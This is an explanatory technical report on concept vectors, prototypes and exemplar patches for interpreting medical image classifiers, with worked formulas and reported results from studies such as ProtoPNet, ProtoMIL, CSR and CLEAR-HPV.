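# Concept vectors and exemplar patches for interpreting medical image classifiers

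## Patch-based classifiers and the idea of a concept vector

A medical image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a medical image and returns a diagnosis, a grade or a risk. Many of these classifiers work on small squares of the image, called patches, and some compare each patch with a set of learned reference points called concept vectors. A concept vector is a list of numbers, so people work out what it stands for by looking at the patches that match it best, which are called its exemplars. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted 486 medical imaging studies that use learned reference points in some form, more than four-fifths of them from 2024 or later.

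### Why classifiers work on patches

Pathology images are divided into patches because they are so large. A scanner turns a glass slide of stained tissue into a whole-slide image, often with billions of pixels. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) gives two reasons for dividing such an image: a network cannot feasibly process all of it at once, and hospitals rarely have labels finer than one diagnosis per slide, because pixel-by-pixel annotations are so hard to obtain. Shrinking the image would make it easier to process, but *Advances in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Analysis* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) points out that this loses much of the detail that distinguishes one tissue from another. Patches also force a choice between detail and context, since high magnification shows single cells well but their surroundings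 badly, and low magnification does the reverse.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) splits a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into an 8 by 8 grid of squares, each 64 pixels wide. A network could process an X-ray of this size whole, but dividing it helps explain the diagnosis because every contribution comes from a known square.

### From patches to one prediction

*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a current whole-slide pipeline. Software removes the blank glass and divides the remaining tissue into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, each about an eighth of a millimeter across. The 10,484 slides gave 141.1 million patches, or roughly 13,500 per slide. An encoder, a network that others had already trained on pathology images, then turns each patch into a list of 1,536 numbers called its embedding. Nobody assigned a meaning to the individual numbers, but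 the embedding is useful because patches that look alike tend to get similar lists.

The slide is now a table with one row per patch and 1,536 columns. Researchers usually leave the encoder unchanged because training it with the rest of the classifier would require holding all of a slide's patches in a graphics processor's memory at once. Wang and colleagues note that the patches do not fit.

The classifier must still turn about 13,500 rows into one answer, with one label per slide to learn from. Training on many patches that share a single label for the whole image is called multiple instance learning. In its classical form, as Ilse and colleagues describe it, every patch has its own true label, which is unknown. The slide is positive if at least one patch is positive, and negative otherwise. The order of the patches does not matter.

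The step that merges the patches is called pooling. Max pooling keeps the highest value found in any patch, and mean pooling averages all of them. Both rules are fixed in advance, and either can suit a task badly. If 50 patches out of 13,500 contain tumor, for example, a plain average gives them less than half a percent of the say. Ilse and colleagues proposed attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights the network learns:

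slide embedding = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_K h_K

Here h_k is the embedding of patch k and a_k is its weight. A small two-layer network gives each patch a raw score. The patch's weight is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials over all patches, so the weights of a slide add up to 1. Three patches with raw scores 0, 0 and 3 get weights of about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91. A final layer turns the slide embedding into a prediction. Training uses errors in that prediction to adjust the weighting network too, so the network learns to favor some patches without anyone having marked them.

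### What a heatmap shows

Attention weights are easy to display as a heatmap. *Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk Prediction Based on Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) uses a common method, which places each patch's score at the patch's coordinates on the slide, smooths the result, assigns warm colors to high weights, and overlays the heatmap on the tissue.

Many researchers rescale the scores in such maps within each slide so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The top patch of a healthy slide then gets the same red as the top patch of a cancerous one. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) used this rescaling on fields from five slides, and its attention maps of tumor-free slides always contained strong false-positive regions. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales in the same way and treats the maps as qualitative evidence only, because the model learned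 from slide-level labels. Attention weights are also never negative, so a weight of 0.91 means that the patch dominated the average but doesn't show whether it pushed the prediction toward cancer or away from it.

MedicalPatchNet avoids both difficulties by not using learned weights. The same network processes each of the 64 squares separately and gives it a raw score, or logit, for each of 14 labels, such as pleural effusion or fracture. For each label, the classifier averages the logits over the squares and converts the average into a probability. The map of these logits therefore shows exactly how much each square counted for or against the finding. The network does not combine information from different squares before the averaging, so the map includes all the evidence that affects the diagnosis.

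The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. Wienholt and colleagues trained the model on 223,414 X-rays and compared it with the same type of network applied to the whole image. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Over the ten findings for which radiologists had drawn outlines, the restricted model scored 0.907 and the whole-image network 0.908. Over all 14 labels, they scored 0.902 and 0.911. The highest point of the restricted model's map fell inside the radiologist's outline in 48.5% of cases on average, compared with 81.4% for a radiologist and 37.6% for Grad-CAM, a widely used method that computes a heatmap from an ordinary network after training.

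Wienholt and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on that comparison. Suppose every X-ray with a fracture carries a small letter "R", all the others carry an "L", and a network learns to read the letters. A map that accurately showed what the network used would highlight the letter and score zero, while one that highlighted random bones would score higher. In a similar case from their own data, the model wrongly labeled an X-ray as showing a pneumothorax (air around the lung), and the map traced the chest tube used to treat that condition.

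In that case location was enough, because a chest tube is conspicuous and a reader who sees it highlighted can guess the rest. Tissue is harder to interpret. One patch may contain tumor glands, immune cells and scar tissue, and highlighting the whole patch doesn't show which one mattered. Qin and colleagues criticize attention maps for this reason, since they locate the evidence without showing what in the tissue drove the decision. When the relevant pattern runs through most of the slide, the map may highlight most of the slide. Exact attribution to patches, as in MedicalPatchNet, doesn't solve this problem. Wienholt and colleagues list as a limitation that their maps show where the evidence for a finding arises but not which visual concept inside the patch is responsible.

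### Concept vectors, activations and exemplars

Concept vectors are an attempt to show what a classifier responds to in an image. A concept vector is a learned direction or point in embedding space. It has as many numbers as a patch's embedding, so a computer can compare the two directly. The result, called the activation, is a single number for how strongly the patch matches the vector. Exemplars are patches taken from the top of a large collection sorted by activation, and the set of exemplars shown for one vector is its gallery. In Qin and colleagues' system, the top patches for concept number 7920 show striated muscle, and those for number 2957 show cells full of small cavities. These descriptions came after training, which used no list of tissue types and no labels on patches.

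Two formulas for the activation are common. As an example, suppose an encoder gives only two numbers per patch, a patch has the embedding z = (0.6, 0.8), and the concept vector is c = (1, 0).

The inner product multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6

The inner product measures how far the embedding extends in the direction of the concept vector. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) used it in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, but set values below a threshold to zero because a low value means only that the patch is not close to the concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) uses the inner product without a threshold.

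The second formula treats the concept vector as a point, and the activation falls as the squared distance d² from that point grows. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced it with ProtoPNet, a network for recognizing bird species:

activation = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when a patch lies exactly on the vector. For the patch above, d² = (0.6 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. With ε = 0.0001, the activation is log(1.80 / 0.8001), or about 0.81, and the maximum is about 9.2. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the highest activation in the image was 3.954 for a vector that stood for that species' head and 1.447 for one that stood for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31.

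The choice of formula can change which patches end up in the gallery. Doubling the embedding to (1.2, 1.6) keeps its direction but doubles the inner product to 1.2. The squared distance grows to 2.60, so the second activation drops to about 0.33. The match has improved under the first formula but worsened under the second. The two formulas rank patches identically if every embedding and every concept vector has length one, because d² then equals 2 minus twice the inner product. Yeh and colleagues scale their vectors this way. Cosine similarity, which Le and colleagues list as another common choice, includes the same scaling.

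### Vectors with and without concept labels

Researchers can also decide in advance what a vector will represent. Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) did this in *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*. Their classifiers predicted from ordinary stained slides whether a breast tumor carries the estrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor or the protein HER2. To learn which tissue features were associated with each prediction, the researchers consulted breast pathologists and chose six concepts, including low-grade carcinoma and immune cells within the tumor.

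For each concept, Gamble and colleagues sampled at least 100 patches from regions that pathologists had marked, along with random patches for contrast, and recorded the output of a late layer of the classifier for each patch. They then fitted a linear boundary between the concept patches and the random ones. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is the concept activation vector. They used it to test whether a small step along the vector would raise the classifier's score for a given class, rather than to find exemplars, as with the vectors described so far, and reported the share of that class's patches for which it would. Estrogen-receptor-positive predictions were associated with the low-grade concept, and negative ones with immune cells, as pathologists would expect.

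A vector fitted to labeled patches can be named after their label, provided that the patches have nothing else in common. But this approach can only test concepts that somebody thought to label. Yeh and colleagues add that hand-picked concepts may bias the result toward the expectations of the people who chose them, and that even ten high-scoring concepts may fall far short of explaining the predictions.

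Gamble and colleagues also grouped tumor patches into 25 clusters by visual similarity, without concept labels. They showed five pathologists the ten patches nearest to each cluster's center, each from a different case. The cluster center serves as a concept vector, and the ten patches are its gallery. The pathologists, who did not know the classifiers' predictions, described what they saw. Two of the clusters stood out for pools of mucus outside the cells, a feature that was not among the six chosen concepts. The classifiers had mostly called the patches in one of these clusters receptor-negative, although other studies find such tumors to be mostly receptor-positive. Gamble and colleagues suspect that there were too few training examples. The labeled concept vectors could not have revealed this discrepancy. However, the clusters came from the embeddings of a separate image-similarity network,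 so they show how that network groups tissue, which may differ from how the classifiers do.

The rest of the report covers vectors learned without concept labels. Some are prototypes, trained as part of a classifier that bases its decisions on similarity to them. Others come from analyzing an existing encoder. In both cases, people must infer a vector's meaning from its exemplars, which raises three questions.

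A gallery might show ten patches out of 141 million, usually from the extreme top of the ranking, and patches with middling activations may look quite different. Interpreting the gallery also takes expertise. Gamble and colleagues relied on pathologists, while a patient, a programmer or a doctor from another specialty would have much less knowledge to draw on. Different vectors may also share a theme, because neither activation formula prevents two vectors from being close together and having the same top patches. This often happens unless something in training keeps them apart.

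## Prototypes trained together with the classifier

Training prototypes as part of a classifier grew out of ProtoPNet, the bird-recognition network whose activation formula appeared above, and has spread widely in medicine. Of the 22 image-classification studies that Le and colleagues examined in detail, 19 adjust their prototypes by gradient descent, as ProtoPNet does, and 15 explain predictions by pointing to matching image regions.

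### From image to class score

ProtoPNet's encoder turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, with a separate embedding for each of the 49 locations. Each location corresponds to a region of the photograph and serves the same purpose as a patch on a slide, although ProtoPNet does not cut the photograph into patches. Chen and colleagues gave the network ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, or 2,000 in all.

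For each prototype, the network computes the activation at all 49 locations and keeps the highest value, which measures how strongly the prototype's pattern appears anywhere in the image. A linear layer then computes a class score for each species as a weighted sum of the 2,000 maxima, with separate weights for each species. The network converts these scores into probabilities.

Suppose there are only two species, A and B, with two prototypes each. In one photograph the highest activations are 6 and 4 for A's prototypes and 1 and 2 for B's. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other:

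score for A = 6 + 4 − 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 8.5

score for B = 1 + 2 − 0.5 × (6 + 4) = −2

Chen and colleagues show the same kind of sum for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matched one of that species' prototypes with an activation of 6.499, and its wing matched another with 4.392. Because the score depends only on these comparisons, anyone can trace it back to them.

### The cluster and separation costs

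Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes while the final weights stay at 1 and −0.5. It minimizes the sum

cross-entropy + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the other two terms, the cluster cost and the separation cost. For n training images, with z standing for the embedding of a location and p for a prototype, they are

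Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over locations z in image i and prototypes p of the image's own class

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over locations z in image i and prototypes p of all other classes

The cluster cost falls when every image has at least one location close to a prototype of its own class. The separation cost has a minus sign, so it falls when the closest prototype from any other class is far from every location in the image. In the sparrow example above, the squared distance was about 0.02 to the head prototype of the bird's own species and 0.31 to that of a Brewer's sparrow. If no other prototypes were closer, that photograph would add 0.02 to the first sum and subtract 0.31 from the second.

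Together the costs push prototypes toward features that are typical of one class and rare in the others. A prototype that matched leaves, for instance, would lie close to locations in photographs of many species, which would raise the separation cost. The fixed weight of −0.5 also discourages such prototypes, because a match with another species' prototype lowers the score of the correct species. Chen and colleagues still found some prototypes whose nearest matches came from a mixture of species. These prototypes usually showed background, and they can be pruned automatically.

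Two prototypes of the same class can become duplicates without penalty, because the cluster cost counts only the closest prototype of the right class and the separation cost compares only different classes.

### Projection onto real image regions

After the first stage, a prototype is a point in embedding space that may not coincide with any real image. An earlier network, which Chen and colleagues cite as the closest relative of theirs, used a decoder to draw its prototypes, and the drawings were unrealistic when the training data were natural photographs. ProtoPNet uses projection instead. The second stage moves each prototype to the nearest embedding found in the training images of its class:

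p ← the z that minimizes ‖z − p‖, over all locations in training images of p's class

The prototype is now identical to the embedding of a known location in a known photograph, which can serve as its exemplar.

Chen and colleagues proved that moving the prototypes does not change a correct prediction if they move only a short way relative to their distance from the image's embeddings and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. The theorem also assumes weights of 1 and 0 in the final layer. With ten prototypes per class, the required gap is between about 14 and 16, which is large compared with activations of 4 or 6, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

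The third stage adjusts the final weights while the encoder and prototypes stay fixed, with a penalty that pushes negative weights toward zero. In the two-species example, the scores would become 10 and 3. Chen and colleagues prefer this because the network's classifications then depend less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

ProtoPNet needs only one class label per image. On bird photographs cropped to the bird, its accuracy stayed within 3.5 percentage points of the same encoders without prototypes. It scored 76.1% with one encoder, compared with 74.6% without prototypes, and 78.0% with another, compared with 81.5%. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect.

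*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of networks of this type, lists the reasons for considering ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two hold by construction, but the third depends on the result of training. Projection ties a prototype to a real image but does not establish what in that image matters. Le and colleagues add that in deep networks the embedding of one location also depends on pixels well outside the displayed region.

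### Carrying prototypes to whole-slide images

The label of a whole-slide image may depend on a small fraction of its patches, whereas most locations in a cropped photograph of a bird are relevant to its label. *ProtoMIL* (Rymarczyk, Pardyl and colleagues, 2021) adapted ProtoPNet to whole-slide images, using only one label per slide.

Their network computes one activation per prototype for each patch, as ProtoPNet does for a photograph. It then combines the patches with Ilse and colleagues' attention pooling, but averages the patches' activations instead of their embeddings. A linear layer turns the averages into a prediction. Averaging activations makes the attention weights more informative, because the activations of a heavily weighted patch show which prototypes it resembled, and therefore which class it supported.

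Rare tumor tissue causes trouble during training. Camelyon16, a collection of 399 slides labeled as normal or tumor, has an average of 8,871 patches per slide, and less than 10% of the patches contain tumor. Rymarczyk and colleagues warn that ordinary training can then produce prototypes of the negative class only. Their solution is to multiply each patch's contribution to the two costs by its attention weight. For a slide with K patches, where patch k has the attention weight a_k, the cluster cost becomes

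Clst = (1/K) Σ_k a_k min ‖z − p‖², over locations z in patch k and prototypes p of the slide's class

The separation cost changes in the same way. Patches with high attention now influence the prototypes more, and in positive slides these patches tend to contain tumor. However, the method depends on the quality of the attention weights, which the network must also learn from the slide labels.

Projection is also less reliable here than in ProtoPNet, because it moves a tumor prototype to the nearest patch from any slide labeled tumor, and most patches on such a slide may be healthy. Rymarczyk and colleagues therefore check the six training patches nearest to each prototype and remove the prototype if too few of them come from slides of its class. On Camelyon16, this reduced the number of prototypes from 10 to an average of 6.4 and left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.935 before and 0.937 after).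 On slides of two types of lung cancer, the AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.880.

The unpruned network did better on some datasets than on others. The table compares its AUROC with those of plain attention pooling and TransMIL, a more elaborate network that passes information between patches. Rymarczyk and colleagues took the comparison values from earlier publications, so small differences mean little.

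| Dataset | ProtoMIL | Attention pooling | TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, 58 small images | 0.886 | 0.856 | – |
| Colon tissue, 100 small images | 0.932 | 0.973 | – |
| Camelyon16, 399 slides | 0.935 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Lung cancer type, 1,016 slides | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.960 |

A fifth dataset, of kidney cancers, is hard to use because the paper gives two different AUROC values for the same unpruned network, 0.961 and 0.988.

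ProtoMIL gives patch-level examples using only slide-level labels, but Rymarczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a prototype's meaning may not be obvious. Even after projection, a viewer may be unsure which attribute of the patch the prototype represents.

*PEAR-MIL* (2026) uses slide labels to learn prototypes for the classes and for the background. Each prototype serves as a query that retrieves similar patches from the slide. The model combines this retrieved evidence with an ordinary attention-based slide embedding, so the prototypes are only one of two sources for the decision. In ProtoPNet and ProtoMIL, every score passes through the prototypes.

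### Prostate grading with labeled patches first

In *Adaptive Prototype-Based Interpretable Grading of Prostate Cancer*, Bhattacharyya, Dutta and Mitra (2026) doubt that slide labels are enough to start from. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the architecture of its glands. In Gleason pattern 3 the glands are separate, in pattern 4 they are fused or poorly formed, and in pattern 5 the tumor cells no longer form proper glands. A slide's label gives its two main patterns but not their locations.

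Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe prototype discovery from such labels alone as unstable and sensitive to class imbalance. One reason they give is that several cancerous patterns can occur on one slide, so a label of "4 and 3" does not identify which patches should shape the prototypes for pattern 4. The other is that patches and whole slides differ in their statistical distributions, so what works for one may not work for the other. Both arguments are plausible, and the first is consistent with ProtoMIL's difficulty with rare tumor patches. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not test the claim directly, since every model in their comparison of training stages starts from labeled patches.

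Their model, ADAPT, has three training stages. The first trains a ProtoPNet on 16,472 patches, about 4,000 each for benign tissue and the three patterns. It uses the same two loss terms and the same projection.

The second stage uses slide labels. For each pattern, the model averages the probabilities of the few patches that match it best, between three and seven of them, to get a probability for the slide. An average over all patches would dilute a small tumor, while the single highest value could come from one misleading patch. Two extra loss terms deal with mistakes:

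- If the model misses a pattern that the slide has, the alignment term takes the patch with the highest probability for that pattern and pulls it toward the pattern's nearest prototype.
- If the model finds a pattern that the slide lacks, the repulsion term takes the patches with a probability above 0.5 for that pattern and pushes them away from its prototypes.

In the third stage, the prototypes stay fixed and a small network learns to weight them. For every patch, it multiplies each prototype's activation by a weight between 0 and 1. The loss penalizes prototypes that get high weights on slides without their pattern, and penalizes them more if they also get high weights on slides with it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this dynamic pruning, because a prototype can have little weight on one patch and still contribute on another.

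They trained the model on PANDA, a collection of prostate biopsies from several centers, and measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive calls that are correct with the share of true cases found and has a maximum of 1. After patch training alone, the average F1 over the three patterns was between 0.62 and 0.65, depending on the number of prototypes. Training on slides raised it to between 0.77 and 0.81. With four prototypes per class, which worked best, the third stage added about 0.02, bringing the score to 0.831. Most of the improvement after patch training therefore came from the slide labels.

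The model performed about as well on SICAP, a set of 119 slides it had not trained on, as it did on PANDA. Its F1 scores for patterns 3, 4 and 5 were 0.810, 0.876 and 0.776 on SICAP, compared with 0.848, 0.891 and 0.754 on PANDA.

Because the patches are labelled, each prototype comes with the Gleason pattern that an expert assigned to its source patch. Prototypes with high weights showed the expected glands, but some with weights below 0.5 showed supporting tissue, benign glands, noise or even the wrong Gleason pattern. Patch labels have the same weakness as whole-slide labels, on a smaller scale. A patch with pattern 4 also contains other tissue, and a prototype can end up representing that tissue instead.

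### Prototypes for named concepts

All the prototypes described so far belong to a diagnosis or a grade, and the viewer must work out which visible feature each one represents. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) instead attach each prototype to a named finding, such as a lung opacity or an enlarged heart. To train their network, CSR, they need each image's diagnosis and a list of the findings present, but not outlines of where the findings are.

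CSR first trains a model to predict the findings. For each finding, the model scores every location in the image's grid. CSR converts these scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the locations' embeddings. The resulting local concept vector represents, for example, the opacity in that one X-ray.

A local concept vector often fails to highlight the same finding in other images. For example, Huy and colleagues show that a pacemaker vector from one X-ray did not locate the device in new ones. CSR therefore learns a set of prototypes for each finding, 100 in the main experiments. It also learns a projector, a small network trained to map embeddings into a space where vectors for the same finding are close together and vectors for different findings are far apart.

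A contrastive objective produces this arrangement. Let v be a local concept vector after the projector has mapped it, and let p₁, …, p_M be the prototypes of finding k, all scaled to length one. CSR first computes how similar v is to the finding as a whole:

sim_k(v) = Σ_m q_m ⟨p_m, v⟩, where q_m = exp(γ⟨p_m, v⟩) / Σ_j exp(γ⟨p_j, v⟩)

The brackets stand for the inner product, which equals the cosine similarity here. The weights q_m add up to 1 and favor the prototypes nearest to v. If a finding has two prototypes with similarities 0.9 and 0.1, and γ is 5, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and sim_k(v) is about 0.89. A finding can therefore take several forms, since v only has to resemble one of them.

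The loss then compares the correct finding c with all the others:

loss = −log [ exp(λ sim_c(v)) / Σ_k exp(λ sim_k(v)) ]

This version leaves out a small margin that CSR adds. Suppose the correct finding has a similarity of 0.89, there is one other finding, and λ is 10. The loss is about 0.001 if the other finding's similarity is 0.2, and about 0.34 if it is 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on findings that the network might confuse. As in ProtoPNet, the objective does not separate prototypes that share a label.

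After training, CSR replaces each prototype with the nearest local concept vector and links it to the X-ray that the vector came from. To classify a new image, CSR computes each prototype's highest cosine similarity to any location in the image, and a further layer turns these values into a diagnosis.

Huy and colleagues tested CSR on two chest X-ray datasets, TBX11K and VinDr-CXR, and one skin image dataset, ISIC. The table shows F1 scores as percentages. PIP-Net is a later prototype network that uses fewer prototypes per explanation. A concept bottleneck model has no prototypes and predicts the findings first, then the diagnosis from them. The last column shows how often the highest point of the explanation for tuberculosis fell inside the marked area.

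| Model | TBX11K | VinDr-CXR | ISIC | Inside marked area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 94.1 | 41.4 | 38.5 | 8.8% |
| PIP-Net | 94.0 | 45.1 | 69.9 | 19.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 88.6 | 50.1 | 45.5 | 55.1% |
| CSR | 94.4 | 54.6 | 71.5 | 60.9% |
| CSR after a doctor's review | 94.0 | – | – | 79.5% |

On TBX11K, the prototype networks are almost equally accurate but differ greatly in where their explanations point. ProtoPNet's low figure does not prove that its explanations are wrong, because the network may have used something outside the marked area and shown it correctly, as with the letters in Wienholt and colleagues' example. Either way, the explanation would usually direct a doctor to the wrong part of the X-ray.

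The finding labels also make explanations shorter. The ProtoPNet that scored 94.1 used 3,000 prototypes for every prediction, while CSR shows the best match for each of 14 findings.

### Letting doctors correct the network

Because the prototypes have names and source images, a doctor can inspect them and delete the bad ones before the network is used. The last row of the table shows the results after a doctor removed 14 of 1,400 prototypes. The explanations fell inside the marked area much more often, while the F1 score dropped by 0.4 points. Huy and colleagues suspect that some of the original accuracy came from shortcuts, which are clues that happen to occur with the disease in the data.

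Doctors can also intervene on a single image by rejecting a finding, which sets its activations to zero, or by drawing boxes around regions to use (positive) or ignore (negative). CSR multiplies the similarity at each location by 1 inside a positive box, by 0 inside a negative box, and by a number in between elsewhere (0.2 in the experiments). Suppose a prototype's best match has a similarity of 0.6 but lies outside the boxes, and a location inside a positive box has a similarity of 0.4. The first value drops to 0.12, so the second becomes the prototype's activation.

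There is little evidence that these corrections help. Huy and colleagues tested them on TBX11K with one medical student and one person without medical training, and only on cases where the two leading diagnoses had similar probabilities. The student's boxes raised the F1 score from 94.4 to 94.7, and rejecting findings raised it to 95.1. The other participant, who could only draw boxes, reached 94.5. Using the dataset's own tuberculosis outlines as perfect boxes gave only 94.9. The high starting score left little room to improve, and the effects might be larger or smaller with practicing doctors working on harder cases.

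A box can also strengthen a mistake if the network takes what is inside it for the wrong finding, so Huy and colleagues advise rejecting that finding at the same time. *GRAPE* (2026), which builds on CSR, adds an automatic check. The doctor names the finding in the box, and the system compares the region's similarity to that finding with its similarity to the others. If the similarities do not match the doctor's label, the system flags the mismatch before applying the correction.

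## Concept vectors found in an existing encoder

Every network in the previous section learned its prototypes while learning to classify. Researchers can also take an encoder that is already trained, leave it unchanged, and search its embeddings for concept vectors. This needs much less computation and works with encoders that other groups have published. But the original classifier does not use these vectors in its calculation, so researchers must test separately whether the vectors account for its predictions.

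### Clustering the patches

K-means clustering is the simplest way to find such vectors. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many points in embedding space. It assigns each patch to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its patches, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. This lowers the total squared distance

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

where hᵢ is the embedding of patch i and μ_c(i) is the center of its cluster. The final centers serve as the concept vectors, as with Gamble and colleagues' clusters.

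Plain k-means treats all patches alike, so common background tissue can take up many of the clusters. *CLEAR-HPV* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more influence to patches that matter more for a classifier's prediction. The classifier predicts whether a head and neck tumor carries human papillomavirus (HPV), which is associated with better survival. HPV-positive tumors often look basaloid, with densely packed dark cells, while HPV-negative tumors more often produce keratin, the tough protein in skin and nails. The two appearances overlap so much that hospitals rely on separate laboratory tests.

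The classifier, CLAM, uses attention pooling. It first converts each patch's 1,536-number encoder embedding into a new embedding suited to the task, and CLEAR-HPV clusters these new embeddings. It multiplies each patch's squared distance by the patch's attention weight αᵢ:

Σᵢ αᵢ ‖hᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

The weights are rescaled to average 1 within each slide, so that slides of different sizes are comparable. If a cluster contains two patches whose first coordinates are 2 and 6, the center's first coordinate would be 4 without attention weights. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, it is (1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6) / 2 = 3, which is closer to the patch with more attention.

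CLEAR-HPV uses ten clusters and describes a slide by ten fractions, one for each concept. If 2,000 of a slide's 10,000 patches belong to a concept, that concept's fraction is 0.2. A second version weights each patch in proportion to its attention, so the fraction would rise to 0.6 if those 2,000 patches had an average weight of 3.

Qin and colleagues test how much information the fractions retain by using them to predict HPV status with a simple rule. They note which concepts are more common in HPV-positive training slides, add up the fractions of those concepts in a new slide, and call the slide positive if the sum exceeds a threshold. The main dataset had 106 slides from 102 patients, and the table gives averages over ten splits into training and test slides.

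| Basis of the prediction | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLAM itself | 0.863 | 0.765 |
| Ten concepts, unweighted clustering | 0.889 | 0.749 |
| Ten concepts, attention-weighted clustering | 0.843 | 0.784 |
| Ten concepts from the original encoder embeddings | 0.847 | 0.709 |
| Share of patches with high attention, no concepts | 0.674 | 0.538 |

Ten fractions therefore predict HPV status about as well as the full classifier. The table does not show that attention weighting helps, because clustering the original embeddings, with no input from CLAM, gives almost the same AUROC as the attention-weighted version. Each test set contained only about ten slides, and the AUROCs of the three concept versions had standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.14 across splits.

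Qin and colleagues favor CLAM's embeddings mainly because the resulting concepts separate the two classes more clearly. Clinicians identified one concept as basaloid carcinoma, which was more common in HPV-positive slides, and another as keratinizing carcinoma, which was more common in HPV-negative slides. The clusters from the original embeddings mixed the classes more. Some of this difference is expected because CLAM, unlike the encoder, learned its embeddings and attention weights from HPV labels. Clinicians also recognized inflammatory cells and two kinds of connective tissue. Qin and colleagues chose to display these five concepts because they looked consistent and were easy to identify, so the other five may be harder to name.

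The results on other datasets are harder to interpret. On cervical cancers, the concepts raised accuracy from 0.593 to about 0.75, but 138 of the 146 patients were HPV-positive, so a rule that called every tumor positive would have been right for about 95% of them. Such a rule cannot inflate AUROC, which fell slightly, from 0.684 to 0.650 with attention weighting and 0.671 without. A third dataset contained only HPV-negative tumors, so the rise in accuracy there, from 0.704 to 0.824 with attention weighting and 0.896 without, could simply mean that the classifier predicted negative more often.

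The number of clusters is partly a matter of convenience. Performance was similar with 5, 10 and 15 clusters, and changing the number mostly merged or split similar groups, so Qin and colleagues do not claim that ten is biologically special.

### Concepts that are sufficient for the prediction

CLEAR-HPV finds its concepts first and then checks how well they predict, whereas Yeh and colleagues make prediction part of the search. They define a completeness score, which measures how much of a network's accuracy remains when predictions use only the concept activations.

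The score treats the trained network as two parts. The first turns the image into embeddings, one for each location, and the second turns the embeddings into a prediction. Between them, the method replaces each embedding with its activations for m concept vectors. A small added network, called g, then tries to rebuild the embeddings from the activations, and the unchanged second part makes its prediction from the result. The score is

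completeness = (accuracy from activations − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a network with 50 equally common classes has an accuracy of 0.90, which falls to 0.86 when it predicts from the activations alone. Guessing would give 0.02, so the completeness is (0.86 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.95. A new classifier could also predict from the activations, but keeping the second part of the original network makes the score depend on the network under study and requires less training.

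Concepts that are useless separately can be sufficient together. Yeh and colleagues demonstrate this with the function XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Each input is a concept and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the first of three inputs is 1 and the second is 0, the output is 1 when the third is 0 and 0 when the third is 1. Knowing only two of the three concepts is therefore no better than guessing, so their completeness is 0, while all three have a completeness of 1.

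The XOR example is a problem for methods that score concepts one at a time. Yeh and colleagues point out that testing a small step along a concept activation vector, as described in the first section, assumes a roughly linear relationship and could miss every concept in the example. They instead use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the completeness score among the concepts. A concept's share is the average amount by which adding it raises the score, over all the orders in which the concepts could be added. In the XOR example, only the last concept added raises the score. Each concept is equally likely to be last, so with three inputs each gets one third.

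To find the vectors, the method adjusts them and g together while the original network stays fixed. It maximizes

log P(y | activations) + λ₁ × A − λ₂ × B

A = average of ⟨z, c⟩ over the K patches closest to each concept vector c

B = average of ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩ over all pairs of different concept vectors

The first term is high when the network gives the correct label y a high probability from the activations alone. The second pulls each vector toward its K closest patches, so that its exemplars resemble one another. The third, the pairwise term, pushes the vectors apart. Yeh and colleagues set K to half the average number of images per class and recommend the largest λ₁ and λ₂ that keep completeness high, usually above 0.95.

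They tested the method on artificial images with up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the labels. An automatic score measured how well five concept vectors could detect those five shapes. It was 0.98 for their method, 0.88 for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and 0.86 for k-means. Their method also did better in a small user study, described later. One of the k-means vectors represented something that had no effect on the labels, which can happen because k-means groups patches that look alike, whether or not they matter to the prediction.

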